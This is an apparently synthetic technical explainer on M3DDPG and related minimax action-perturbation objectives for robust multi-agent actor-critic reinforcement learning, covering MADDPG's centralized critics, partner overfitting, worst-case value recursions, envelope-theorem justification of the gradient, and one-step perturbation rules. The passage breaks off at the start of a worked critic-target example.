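# Minimax Action-Perturbation Objectives in Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Training

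## How agents are trained with centralized critics, and why they fail with new partners

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. The agents may cooperate, compete, or do both. Each agent's results depend on what the others do, and the others are learning too. An agent can therefore learn behaviour that works well with its training partners and opponents but fails with new ones.

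Minimax action-perturbation objectives are one response to this problem. During training, the algorithm treats the other agents as if they had shifted their actions slightly in whatever direction hurts the learner most, and trains the learner to do well anyway. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first method in this family, M3DDPG, which builds on an older algorithm, MADDPG. Most of the family's peculiarities come from how MADDPG trains its agents.

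### Games, policies and critics

The usual formal model is the Markov game. It has a set of states and, for each of N agents, a set of actions, a set of observations and a reward function. At every time step, each agent picks an action, the joint action determines the next state (possibly with some randomness), and each agent i receives a reward $r_i$. Each agent also receives a private observation $o_i$, which may not reveal the whole state.

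An agent's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions. In MADDPG, the policy is a neural network with weights $\theta_i$ that maps each observation $o_i$ to a single action $\mu_i(o_i)$. The return $R_i = \sum_t \gamma^t r_i^t$ is the sum of the agent's rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 per step. The Q function gives the expected return when the agents take given actions in a given state and follow their policies afterwards. A critic is a network that estimates the Q function, and actor-critic methods use it to train a policy network, called the actor.

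A replay buffer and target networks keep the learning stable. The buffer stores past experience, and the algorithm trains on random batches from it instead of only on the latest step. A target network is a copy whose weights slowly follow those of the network being trained, so the learning targets it provides change gradually.

### How MADDPG works

The obvious way to train several agents, which is to give each one a single-agent algorithm that treats the others as part of the environment, works poorly. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) explain why in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, the paper that introduced MADDPG. Each agent's environment keeps changing, because the same action in the same state can lead to a different result once another agent has changed its policy. Stored experience becomes outdated for the same reason.

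The learning signal also weakens as the number of agents grows. Suppose N agents each choose between two actions at random and receive a reward only when all of them pick action 1. A single sample then points the policies in the right direction with probability $0.5^N$, or about one in a thousand for ten agents. Li and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the variance of the gradient can grow exponentially with the number of agents. In this example, the variance shrinks, but the expected gradient shrinks faster than the noise around it.

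MADDPG addresses this problem with a centralized critic, a network used only in training that estimates one agent's future return from state information and the actions of all agents. Given the state and every agent's action, the probability of reaching the next state doesn't depend on the policies that produced those actions, so the environment is stationary for the critic even as the policies change. Each agent has its own critic, which allows agents to have conflicting rewards, as they must in a competitive game.

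Training alternates between two updates. The first fits the critic of agent i by shrinking a squared error:

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N) - y\big)^2\Big], \qquad y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_1', \dots, a_N')$$

Here $x$ is the state information (in the simplest case, everybody's observations put together), $a_1, \dots, a_N$ are the actions the agents took, and $x'$ is what followed. All of these come from the replay buffer. The target $y$ adds the reward agent i really received to the discounted estimate of everything after it, and that estimate comes from the target critic $Q_i'$. The next actions $a_j'$ are the ones that the target copies of the policies would choose at the next observations. (The formula as Lowe and colleagues print it leaves the prime off the observation; CleanMARL's *Multi-Agent Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, the documentation of an open-source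 implementation, has it in place.)

The second update improves the policy by the deterministic policy gradient:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i} \mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_i, \dots, a_N)\Big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\Big]$$

This is the chain rule. The right-hand factor is the slope of the critic with respect to agent i's own action, which gives the direction in which a small change in the action would raise the estimated return. The left-hand factor turns that direction into a change in the policy's weights. Only agent i's action comes from its current policy. CleanMARL points out that the other agents' actions stay at the values stored in the buffer.

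The critic has a slope with respect to an action only if that action varies continuously. For discrete choices such as messages, Lowe and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, a smooth approximation of picking one option from a list. The critic also has a slope with respect to the other agents' actions, since those are inputs too. M3DDPG's update depends on this slope, which MADDPG does not use.

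The critics are used only during training, when the simulator can readily supply every agent's observations and actions. The policies also run after deployment, when an agent usually cannot access its teammates' observations or know what its opponents will do, so each policy takes only its own agent's observation as input. One drawback of this design is that the critic's input grows with the number of agents.

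In an early cooperative task, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach. After 25,000 training episodes, MADDPG listeners reached the right landmark in 84.0% of episodes, compared with 32.0% for DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends, and less than 25% for each of the four other baselines. Listeners that failed had typically learned to ignore the speaker and move to the middle of the landmarks. The gap was narrower in cooperative navigation, where three agents have to cover three landmarks. The average distance to a landmark was 1.767 for MADDPG and 1.858 for DDPG, though MADDPG agents collided much less often.

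### What the centralized critic steadies

Later analysis casts doubt on the idea that a centralized critic simply makes training more stable. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao et al., 2021) compares it with a decentralized critic, which has access only to one agent's own observations and actions. The paper proves that, once the critics have converged, both kinds give the policies the same gradient on average, but the centralized critic's gradient has equal or higher variance. The variance can be higher because a centralized critic distinguishes every combination of actions, so the policy updates have to average over the partners' possible actions using noisy samples, which a decentralized critic has already done in its value estimates.

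A centralized critic does make value learning steadier, because its targets no longer vary with actions it cannot observe. In experiments, centralized and decentralized critics performed about equally in most domains, with the decentralized critic more reliable in several navigation tasks. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis and found that a critic given only the state can also bias the policy when agents have partial information. It lists the M3DDPG paper among the works that took the stabilizing effect for granted. Its theorems cover cooperative agents that learn from fresh experience, whereas MADDPG learns from a replay buffer with deterministic policies, so the results do not apply directly to MADDPG. They are still a good reason not to assume that a centralized critic does more than steady the value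 estimates.

A small matrix game from the 2021 paper shows that agents can miss the best joint action even when a centralized critic values it correctly. Two agents each choose one of three actions. If both choose the first, they earn 11; if one chooses the first and the other the second, they lose 30; if one chooses the first and the other the third, they earn nothing. Against a partner who picks at random, the first action averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, while the third averages about 3.7 for agent 1. A centralized critic quickly learns the correct value of 11 for the best pair, but the policy still moves away from it because the update weights each payoff by how often the partner currently plays the matching action. Over 50 runs per method, agents with either kind of critic settled on the third action, for a return of 5.

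### Why the policy stays fitted to its partners

The same mechanism makes a trained policy dependent on its training partners. MADDPG's actor update uses actions the other agents took during training, so the policy improves only against that behaviour. The critic can in principle evaluate an action no partner has ever chosen, but it has no training data for that action, and its estimate of later rewards still assumes that the usual partners will behave as before. At test time the critic is no longer used, and the policy acts only on its own observation, with no built-in way to detect that a partner is new.

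Lowe and colleagues warn that agents in competitive settings can learn a strong policy by overfitting to their competitors, and that such a policy may fail when the competitors change strategy. Li and colleagues take this problem as the starting point for M3DDPG. They argue that a centralized critic stabilizes training but that the policies can still be brittle.

The standard way to measure this failure is cross-play, which pairs agents from one training run with agents from another run or another method. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) repeated identical training several times and then mixed the resulting pairs. On a small map of a laser-tag game, with nearly full visibility, independently trained policies lost an average of 34.2% of their reward when matched with a partner from another run. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*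 (2018) reports that, in MADDPG's setting, agents trained with the same partners throughout could not cooperate with a new one.

Agents often fail with new partners, but not always. The laser-tag experiments also included gathering and pathfinding tasks, where mixing the pairs did not lower performance, presumably because those tasks require no coordination. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate training runs did almost as well with each other as with copies of themselves. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) cites earlier work in which a 100% win rate fell to 0% with new teammates, but reports a domain where plain independent learners generalized as well as agents trained with a rotating set of partners. Partner overfitting seems to hurt performance when success depends on a convention that varies between training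 runs. The potential benefit of a robust training method therefore depends on how much performance drops on a given task when partners change.

One remedy is to vary the policies that agents train with. Lowe and colleagues trained several sub-policies per agent and drew one at random for each episode. In predator-prey, prey trained this way averaged 0.125 collisions with single-policy predators, compared with 0.201 for single-policy prey. The 2018 paper shuffled which policy played which role at the start of every episode. But in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), a comparison over 96,000 episodes, agents trained on two established kinds of partner population still depended on the procedure that had generated those partners.

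### The four particle tasks

Most of the evidence on minimax methods comes from particle environments, which are small two-dimensional simulations where point-like agents move, chase, block or signal. M3DDPG's experiments used four of these environments. The rewards and numbers of agents below follow the released code, OpenAI's *Multi-Agent Particle Environment*.

| Task | First side | Second side | Reward of the first side | Reward of the second side |
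|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert communication | Alice, who sends a message, and Bob, who must reconstruct it | Eve, who listens in | Eve's error minus Bob's error | Minus Eve's error |
| Keep-away | One agent heading for a target landmark | One adversary that tries to push it away | Minus the agent's distance to the target | The agent's distance to the target minus the adversary's own |
| Physical deception | Two agents that know which of two landmarks is the target | One adversary that does not know | The adversary's distance to the target minus that of the nearer teammate | Minus the adversary's squared distance to the target |
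| Predator-prey | Three slower predators | One faster prey | +10 for each catch, to every predator | −10 for each catch, and a penalty for leaving the arena |

In covert communication, Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve lacks, so they can win by learning to encrypt. In physical deception, the two teammates do best by splitting up to cover both landmarks, so the adversary can't tell which one is the target.

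Two inconsistencies can confuse anyone comparing papers. Li and colleagues describe keep-away as two cooperating agents against one adversary, but the code has one against one, as does Lowe and colleagues' test of policy ensembles on that task. In predator-prey, both papers use "adversary" for the prey, while the code uses it for the predators.

The other three tasks set a team against a single opponent, taking keep-away as coded. For Bob, "the other agents" include his partner, Alice, as well as his opponent, Eve. An objective that treats every other agent as hostile therefore trains Bob to prepare for sabotage by Alice, which may be useful practice or may teach him to distrust a message he needs.

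### Training against the worst case

Instead of using a collection of varied partners, M3DDPG trains each agent to behave well assuming that the others respond in the way that is worst for it. A policy that does tolerably under that assumption should be hurt less by milder changes of partner. The approach is practical because the centralized critic already takes the other agents' actions as inputs, so the algorithm can use the critic to find harmful actions and needs no extra opponents.

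The literature calls this a minimax objective, a name that fits problems stated in losses, where one chooses the policy whose maximum loss is smallest. Reinforcement learning uses rewards, so the other agents' actions *minimize* the learner's return and the learner picks the policy that *maximizes* that minimum, which is strictly a maximin. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote but keep "minimax" for consistency with earlier work, and later papers in the family are easiest to read with the same convention.

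## The worst-case objective

Before any approximation, M3DDPG's objective puts no limit on how far the other agents' actions can move. Agent i chooses its policy weights $\theta_i$ to maximize

$$J_M(\theta_i) = \min_{a^t_{j \neq i}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_i\big] \qquad \text{with } a_i^t = \mu_i(o_i^t) \text{ at every step } t$$

Agent i follows its policy, and at every time step the other agents take the actions that minimize $R_i$, agent i's discounted return over the episode. Each state depends on all the agents' earlier actions, so the others can make moves early in an episode that do no immediate harm but set up a larger loss later.

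### The worst-case recursion

To turn this into something a critic can learn, Li and colleagues define a modified Q function:

$$Q_{M,i}(s, a_1, \dots, a_N) = r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{a'_{j \neq i}} Q_{M,i}(s', a'_1, \dots, a'_N)\Big|_{a'_i = \mu_i(o'_i)}\Big]$$

$Q_{M,i}$ is the reward for the current actions plus the discounted return from the next state onward, assuming that from then on the other agents choose the actions that minimize agent i's return while agent i follows its policy. The objective $J_M$ is the average, over starting states, of the lowest value of $Q_{M,i}$ that the others can produce with their first actions. Because $Q_{M,i}$ is defined for any current actions, including those the agents actually took, the critic can learn from ordinary experience in the replay buffer.

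The two formulas are not quite equivalent. The first puts the minimum outside the expectation, as if the other agents had to fix their whole sequence of actions in advance. The recursion puts it inside, so they choose each action after seeing the current state. Being able to react lets them do at least as much damage, so the recursion can give a lower value whenever chance affects the states. The algorithm and the rest of this discussion use the recursion.

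For a fixed policy, a recursion of this kind has exactly one solution, which equals the policy's return against its most damaging opponent. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, prove this for games with finitely many states, bounded action sets and continuous rewards. If two candidate value functions differ by at most d everywhere, their minima over the same set of actions also differ by at most d, and discounting shrinks this bound to γd. Each repetition shrinks the bound again, so all candidates converge to the same solution. The theorem shows that M3DDPG's critic has a well-defined target, but it does not show that training reaches it, because the critic is a neural network and the policy keeps changing.

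The critic update keeps MADDPG's squared error and changes the target:

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q'_{M,i}(x', a'^{*}_1, \dots, a'_i, \dots, a'^{*}_N), \qquad a'^{*}_{j \neq i} = \arg\min_{a'_{j \neq i}} Q'_{M,i}(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_N)$$

Agent i's next action $a'_i$ still comes from its target policy. The actor update changes in the same way:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_M = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_{M,i}(x, a^{*}_1, \dots, a_i, \dots, a^{*}_N)\Big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\Big], \qquad a^{*}_{j \neq i} = \arg\min_{a_{j \neq i}} Q_{M,i}(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

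The method differs from MADDPG only in the other agents' actions. In the critic's target, the most harmful actions replace the ones the target policies would choose, and in the actor update, they replace the ones stored in the buffer. In the simulator, every agent follows an ordinary policy plus exploration noise and never plays these harmful actions.

### The imagined adversary

The inner minimization is over the other agents' actions, with agent i's action held fixed. So within each time step, agent i moves first and the others respond knowing its action. They also know its policy, so they can plan around its later actions. And they know the full state information, because the critic takes every agent's observations as input.

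Real opponents in the particle environments have much less information than the imagined adversary, because they move at the same time as the learner and see only their own observations. In physical deception, the imagined adversary knows which landmark is the target, so the two teammates gain nothing by bluffing under the exact objective.

Real opponents have their own goals, but the worst-case objective replaces them with a single imagined opponent that chooses all the other agents' actions jointly to minimize agent i's return. This turns a game with N agents and N reward functions into a two-player zero-sum game between agent i and everyone else. The learner then needs no beliefs about what the other agents want. The exact $J_M$ is a lower bound on the policy's expected return, whatever the others do and whether or not they coordinate.

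All the agents train this way at the same time, and their assumptions about who opposes whom are inconsistent. In predator-prey, the first predator prepares for an alliance of the prey and the other two predators, while the second prepares for one that includes the first. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in a mixed environment one would ideally perturb only the competitors' actions. They say that smaller perturbations to collaborators' actions improved the policies further, but give no figures.

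### Minimax-Q and the order of moves

The idea of learning against a worst-case opponent goes back to minimax-Q, an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games that Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, introduced. It learns a value for each combination of state s, own action a and opponent's action o, and computes the value of a state as

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{o} \sum_{a} \pi(a)\, Q(s, a, o)$$

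Here π is a probability distribution over the agent's own actions. The opponent knows the probabilities but not which action the agent will draw. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing one option with certainty loses to this opponent, for a value of −1, while playing each option a third of the time guarantees 0 on average. Finding the best probabilities requires solving a linear program at every update.

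If the players take turns instead, the opponent sees the agent's action before replying, so randomness no longer helps and the formula reduces to $V(s) = \max_a \min_o Q(s, a, o)$. M3DDPG's objective has this turn-taking structure, even though the agents in its test environments move simultaneously. Its use of deterministic policies loses nothing under this objective, but may leave the agents without the protection that unpredictability gives in simultaneous play.

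Littman's experiments show how much that protection can matter. He trained four policies on a simplified soccer game on a four-by-five grid, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning. All four beat a random player in more than 99% of games. He then froze each policy and trained a challenger from scratch to beat it. The minimax-Q policies still won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games, where perfect play would have won about half, and the Q-learning policies won none. Littman attributes the Q-learning losses largely to deterministic policies, because every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. M3DDPG also learns deterministic policies, so it shares this weakness.

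Minimax-Q is also meant for different games than M3DDPG. In a zero-sum game, the opponent gains exactly what the learner loses, so the worst case is a sensible prediction of what a competent opponent will do. Littman notes that the restriction to such games makes it impossible to study cooperation. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that minimax-Q provably converges to the correct values in zero-sum games, but call it "no longer well motivated" outside them.

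The survey also covers two later algorithms, one that treats the other player as a friend and one that treats it as a foe. Friend-Q values a state by the best joint action, assuming the other player will help, and Foe-Q values it by the minimax formula. In these terms, M3DDPG applies the Foe-Q rule to all other agents, including teammates who share the learner's reward.

### Adversaries that act sometimes or only slightly

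An adversary with full control is often too strong to be useful. Tessler and colleagues formalize two natural ways to weaken it, for a single agent whose own actions may go wrong. In the probabilistic version, with probability ρ, an adversary replaces the agent's action with the worst one available. This resembles a robot that somebody occasionally shoves. In the noisy version, the adversary always interferes but only a little, which resembles a robot that is slightly heavier than expected. If the agent picks a and the adversary picks b, the system executes (1 − ρ)a + ρb. (The paper writes α for ρ.)

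The later paper *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) studies the probabilistic version and relates it to models that limit total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

The order in which the agent and the adversary commit matters only in the noise version. With a probabilistic takeover, only one of them acts at each step, so their choices never interact within a step and the best policy can be deterministic. With noise, the two actions combine. Tessler and colleagues give an example with a single state and reward $r(a) = a^2$, where actions lie between −1 and 1. Suppose ρ = 0.1. If the agent commits to a = 1, the adversary replies with −1, the executed action is 0.8, and the reward is 0.64. If the agent chooses 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary doesn't know which action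 to counter, so its best choice is 0 and the agent earns 0.81.

M3DDPG resembles the noisy version, but it disturbs the other agents' actions instead of the learner's own. Li and colleagues point out that, from one agent's perspective, a change in an opponent's action is a special kind of disturbance to the environment. The learner's reward usually depends on how its action combines with the others', so the gap between deterministic and random policies can appear here too.

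Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the adversary has to act during data collection or only in the updates, as in M3DDPG. In simulated robot control, the noisy version kept most of its benefit when the adversary acted only in the updates. The probabilistic version needed the adversary in both data collection and updates. These results are mildly encouraging for M3DDPG, though the experiment involved one agent and a separately trained adversary network. In most of their domains, both versions outperformed the ordinary baseline even without disturbances. The probabilistic version did worse than the baseline at balancing a pole, possibly because an overly strong adversary makes that task impossible.

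### What the radius decides in a team

If the other agents' actions are unrestricted, the objective can leave an agent with nothing to learn. In covert communication, for example, the worst case for Alice is that Eve reconstructs the message perfectly and Bob gets it as wrong as possible, whatever Alice sends. Every message then earns Alice the same return, so the exact objective gives her no reason to encrypt or even to communicate.

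Bounding the other agents' actions fixes this. *ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) restates M3DDPG's objective with a bounded set of allowed actions, and its own method uses a ball of radius ε around the actions that the others' current policies choose. Bob's usual response then matters again, because the harmful action has to stay near it, and his usual response depends on what Alice sent.

Choosing the radius is harder, as a version of the stag hunt shows. In this standard game, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for smaller prey alone. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 4p for cooperating, where p is its partner's effort on a scale from 0 to 1, and a reward of 3 for working alone. If its partner makes full effort, the agent does better by cooperating, since it receives 4 instead of 3.

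If p can be anywhere between 0 and 1, the worst case for cooperation is a partner who does nothing. Cooperation is then worth 0, so an agent following the worst-case rule works alone however reliable its real partner is. If p stays between 1 − ε and 1, cooperation is worth at least 4(1 − ε), which exceeds the 3 from working alone when ε is below 0.25. The agent therefore hunts the stag for a guaranteed 3.2 when ε is 0.2, but works alone when ε is 0.3 because the guarantee drops to 2.8.

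The same threshold appears in the actor's gradient. If the agent spends a share x of its time on the joint hunt, its return is 4px + 3(1 − x), and the slope with respect to x is 4p − 3. Against the real partner, at p = 1, the slope is +1 and training increases cooperation. Against the worst partner within the radius, the slope is 1 − 4ε. Once ε exceeds 0.25, this slope is negative and training reduces cooperation, even though the real partner always cooperates.

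If the partner's current effort is c, the worst case is c − ε, so the learner cooperates only if c is above 0.75 + ε. With a radius of 0.1, it needs the partner's effort to be above 85%, so it would not join a partner at 80%, although an ordinary learner would. The partner is also learning, and if it uses the same objective, each agent's caution gives the other a reason to reduce its effort. Both can then end up earning 3 instead of 4.

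The cut-off also depends on the shape of the payoff. In this example, a partner who fails completely with probability ρ gives the same cut-off, because 4(1 − ρ) falls below 3 once ρ exceeds 0.25. But if the stag escapes unless the partner puts in at least 90% effort, any radius above 0.1 rules out cooperation, while an agent that assumes occasional complete failure would still cooperate up to a failure rate of 25%. Tasks that need precise coordination are therefore a bad fit for a bounded disturbance at every step. The radius also limits each action separately, so small shifts can add up. A partner pushed 0.1 units off course at each step is 2.5 units away after 25 steps, unless its policy steers back.

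In a contest, a larger radius prepares the agent for a stronger opponent. In a team, the radius determines whether the best policy under the objective relies on the partner. Below some threshold, the best policy is to cooperate while allowing for the partner's mistakes, and above it, to do without the partner. The objective does not specify where that threshold lies for a given task, and some later experiments reported excessive pessimism.

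### Ignoring the adversary's reaction

The most harmful adversarial action usually depends on what the learner does, and therefore on agent i's weights $\theta_i$. For example, a predator cutting off a prey has to go left if the prey runs left, so the worst case changes with the prey's weights. Li and colleagues justify the actor update by saying that none of the adversarial actions depend on $\theta_i$, so the deterministic policy gradient theorem applies directly, but this is false for the exact minimizer.

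The update can still be correct, for a different reason. Write $a$ for the learner's action and $b$ for the others' joint action, and let $\varphi(a) = \min_{b} Q(a, b)$, with $b^*(a)$ as the minimizer. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\varphi}{da} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial Q}{\partial b}\,\frac{db^*}{da}$$

with both slopes of Q taken at $b^*$. M3DDPG keeps only the first term. The second accounts for the adversary's reaction, and it vanishes at an exact minimum. If $b^*$ lies inside the allowed set, Q has no slope in b there. If it lies on a smooth edge, it can only slide along the edge, where Q is also flat to first order. This is the envelope theorem, and the version for minima over a set is Danskin's theorem.

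For example, let $Q(a, b) = b^2 + 2ab + a$. The minimizer is $b^* = -a$, which depends on $a$, and the worst-case value is $a - a^2$, with slope $1 - 2a$. Differentiating $Q$ with respect to $a$ while holding $b$ fixed gives $2b + 1$, which also equals $1 - 2a$ at $b = -a$. The shortcut gives the right answer here, even though its stated justification is wrong.

Danskin's theorem requires the allowed set to be closed and bounded and not to depend on the learner's action a, which holds for a ball around the other agents' policies. It also requires Q to have a continuous gradient in a and the minimizer to be unique. When several harmful actions tie, the worst-case value can have a corner. For example, if Q = ab, where b is the other agent's action and both actions lie between −1 and 1, the worst case is −|a| and the best choice is a = 0. The gradient is −1 just to the right of 0 and +1 just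 to the left. Because it doesn't shrink as the learner approaches 0, updates with a fixed step size keep jumping across the best action instead of settling on it.

Neural critics can also break the smoothness condition. Sun and colleagues assume a critic built from ReLU units, which make its output piecewise linear, so its minimum is often at a corner, where the slope is not well defined. For example, if Q = |a − b|, the adversary can always hold Q at 0 by matching a, so the true slope of the worst-case value with respect to a is 0. But differentiating Q with b held fixed gives +1 on one side of the corner and −1 on the other.

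Over a whole episode, the envelope argument allows one to hold the adversary's entire strategy fixed and differentiate the return against it. The gradient must then be averaged over the states that arise when the other agents follow that strategy. Tessler and colleagues derive a gradient of this form, with states drawn from joint play by the agent and its adversary. M3DDPG instead takes its states from a buffer in which the other agents behaved normally. MADDPG also learns from states that older policies produced, but that mismatch shrinks as the policies settle. The mismatch in M3DDPG persists because its imagined adversary never acts in the environment.

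The envelope argument also requires the exact minimizer, which is intractable to find for a neural critic. In the example above, suppose the adversary gets only halfway to its best response and plays b = −a/2. Holding b fixed gives a slope of 1 − a, but the return against this weaker adversary changes at a rate of 1 − 1.5a, and the true worst-case return changes at a rate of 1 − 2a. The neglected term is no longer zero, and the same is true in M3DDPG whenever its single gradient step misses the minimum.

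## How M3DDPG approximates the worst case with one gradient step

The exact update requires finding, for every sample in every batch, the joint action of the other agents that minimizes the critic's output. Li and colleagues consider this search computationally intractable because the actions are continuous and the critic is a nonlinear network. Running many steps of gradient descent on the other agents' actions before each update would approximate the minimizing action, but they judge that this would take too much computation to be practical, so M3DDPG takes a single step.

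M3DDPG uses a technique called multi-agent adversarial learning, adapted from adversarial training, a method for making classifiers more robust. Adversarial training adds a small, deliberately harmful change to each input and trains the classifier to give the right answer anyway. In M3DDPG, the other agents' actions replace the input and the critic's value replaces the classifier's loss, so the harmful change lowers the value instead of raising the loss.

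The step treats the critic as if it were linear near the other agents' usual actions. Let $\delta_j$ be the perturbation of agent j's action and $g_j = \nabla_{a_j} Q_{M,i}$ the critic's gradient with respect to that action. Then

$$Q_{M,i}(x, a_1 + \delta_1, \dots, a_i, \dots, a_N + \delta_N) \approx Q_{M,i}(x, a_1, \dots, a_N) + \sum_{j \neq i} g_j \cdot \delta_j$$

M3DDPG approximates the critic's Q-value as linear in the other agents' action perturbations, so each of those agents contributes its own term to a sum. The algorithm can therefore choose each perturbation separately, without searching over combinations. It moves each action against the gradient of the Q-value with respect to that action, which lowers the linear estimate fastest.

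### One round of training

M3DDPG collects experience exactly as MADDPG does. The changes come in the updates, which each agent i runs in turn:

1. **Sample a batch.** Draw stored samples of $x$, the agents' actions, the rewards and $x'$ from the replay buffer.
2. **Choose the next actions.** The target policies give an action $a'_k = \mu'_k(o'_k)$ for every agent, including agent i.
3. **Differentiate the target critic.** At those actions, compute $g'_j = \nabla_{a'_j} Q'_{M,i}(x', a'_1, \dots, a'_N)$ for every agent other than i.
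4. **Shift the other agents' next actions.** In the simplest version, $a'^{*}_j = a'_j - \alpha_j g'_j$, where $\alpha_j$ is the step size for agent j. Agent i's own next action stays as it is.
5. **Form the critic target.** This is $y = r_i + \gamma\, Q'_{M,i}(x', a'^{*}_1, \dots, a'_i, \dots, a'^{*}_N)$.
6. **Update the critic.** Reduce the squared difference between $y$ and $Q_{M,i}(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, using the stored actions without any shift.
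7. **Update the actor.** Replace agent i's stored action with its current policy's choice, $\mu_i(o_i)$. Differentiate the current critic with respect to the other agents' stored actions and shift them to $a^{*}_j = a_j - \alpha_j g_j$. Then change agent i's policy in the direction that raises the critic's value at this shifted joint action.

When all the agents have finished, the target networks update as in MADDPG.

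The M3DDPG paper's final formula for the critic target takes the gradient at $x$. The gradient should be taken at $x'$, as in an earlier version of the formula, because the actions belong to the next state. The paper also omits the prime on the observations, as the MADDPG paper does.

The adversary perturbs different actions in the two updates. In the critic target, it perturbs the actions the other agents' target policies would take next. In the actor update, it perturbs the other agents' actions stored in the replay buffer, which include exploration noise and may come from much older policies. M3DDPG inherits this difference from MADDPG.

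Suppose a partner once pushed left with a force of 0.2 and has since learned to push with a force of 0.6. With a shift of 0.1, the actor update on the old sample uses a force of 0.1 or 0.3, whichever is worse for the learner. If the target policy matches the partner's current behaviour, a critic target for the same situation uses 0.5 or 0.7. The forces before the shift get closer as the policies settle and old samples leave the buffer, but exploration noise keeps them from matching exactly. When α is small, the shift can easily be smaller than that noise.

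### Three rules for the size of the step

The direction of the step is always against the gradient. Li and colleagues give three rules for its length, which are equations 12, 16 and 17 in their paper:

| Rule | Perturbation | Length of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | $\delta_j = -\alpha_j\, g_j$ | $\alpha_j \lVert g_j \rVert$ |
| Fixed length | $\delta_j = -\alpha_j\, g_j / \lVert g_j \rVert$ | $\alpha_j$ |
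| Proportional | $\delta_j = -\alpha_j\, \lVert a_j \rVert\, g_j / \lVert g_j \rVert$ | $\alpha_j \lVert a_j \rVert$ |

The raw-gradient rule is an ordinary step of gradient descent. It doesn't limit the perturbation's length, which depends on how steep the critic is. The step minimizes the critic's linear approximation plus a penalty on the perturbation's size, $g_j \cdot \delta_j + \lVert \delta_j \rVert^2 / (2\alpha_j)$. Li and colleagues found that a fixed α can make learning very unstable under this rule, because the scale of the gradients changes during training.

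The size of the shift depends on the scale of the rewards and on how the code computes the gradient. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the critic's values and gradients also grow tenfold, and so does the shift. The learner then trains against a stronger adversary, even though the game is the same. If a program averages the critic's output over a batch of 1,024 samples before differentiating, each sample's gradient and shift are 1,024 times smaller than they should be.

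The fixed-length rule removes both problems by dividing the gradient by its length. It also fits the bounded objective better because, if each of the other agents may move its action by at most ε, the fixed-length step with α = ε is the exact worst case for the linear approximation. α then serves as both step size and radius. The gap between this step and the true worst case depends on the critic's curvature.

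The normalized rule shifts every other agent's action by its full α, even if the learner's return hardly depends on that agent. The raw-gradient rule makes the largest shifts to the actions that most affect the learner's return. Normalizing is also unreliable where the gradient is close to zero, because the gradient's direction may then be little more than noise in the critic, but the action still shifts by the full α.

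Li and colleagues report that the fixed-length rule generally works well but that training was still unstable in some hard environments. They suspect that the size of the actions is the cause. Inputs to a classifier usually stay about the same size, but an agent's actions can grow or shrink drastically within one episode, and even a small fixed shift can be much larger than a small action. For example, a partner that is almost still might choose the action (0.006, −0.002), whose length is about 0.006. A shift of 0.1 is about 16 times longer and can send the partner in almost any direction.

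The proportional rule addresses this by making the shift a fixed fraction of the action's length. At α = 0.1, the nearly motionless partner's action shifts by only about 0.0006. But the imagined adversary can then barely change the action of a partner that does nothing, even when a sudden movement by that partner would do the most harm. Li and colleagues don't compare the three rules experimentally, so their suspected cause of the instability remains untested.

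The explanation also depends on how the environment represents actions. In the particle-environment experiments of *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the policy outputs five numbers, one each for holding still and moving right, left, up or down. A Chinese textbook chapter on advanced multi-agent reinforcement learning, *第 21 章 多智能体强化学习进阶*, treats the choices in these environments as discrete and applies the Gumbel-Softmax estimator, which makes the five numbers positive and makes them add up to 1. The length of the action vector then ranges from about 0.45, when all options have equal weight, to 1, when one option has all the weight. In this format, the proportional rule can shorten the fixed-length shift by a factor of at most 2.2, and a partner that holds still has one of the longest possible action vectors. The drastic changes in size that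 motivate the proportional rule can occur only if actions are ordinary continuous vectors, such as forces.

### A worked critic target

For example, a learner might have one partner and a single sample from the buffer, with reward r = 1 and discount factor γ = 0.95. The target critic gives Q′ = 5 for the next state and actions. The partner's target policy would choose the action (0.6, −0.2). The critic's gradient with respect to that action is (0.3, −0.4), and α is 0.1.

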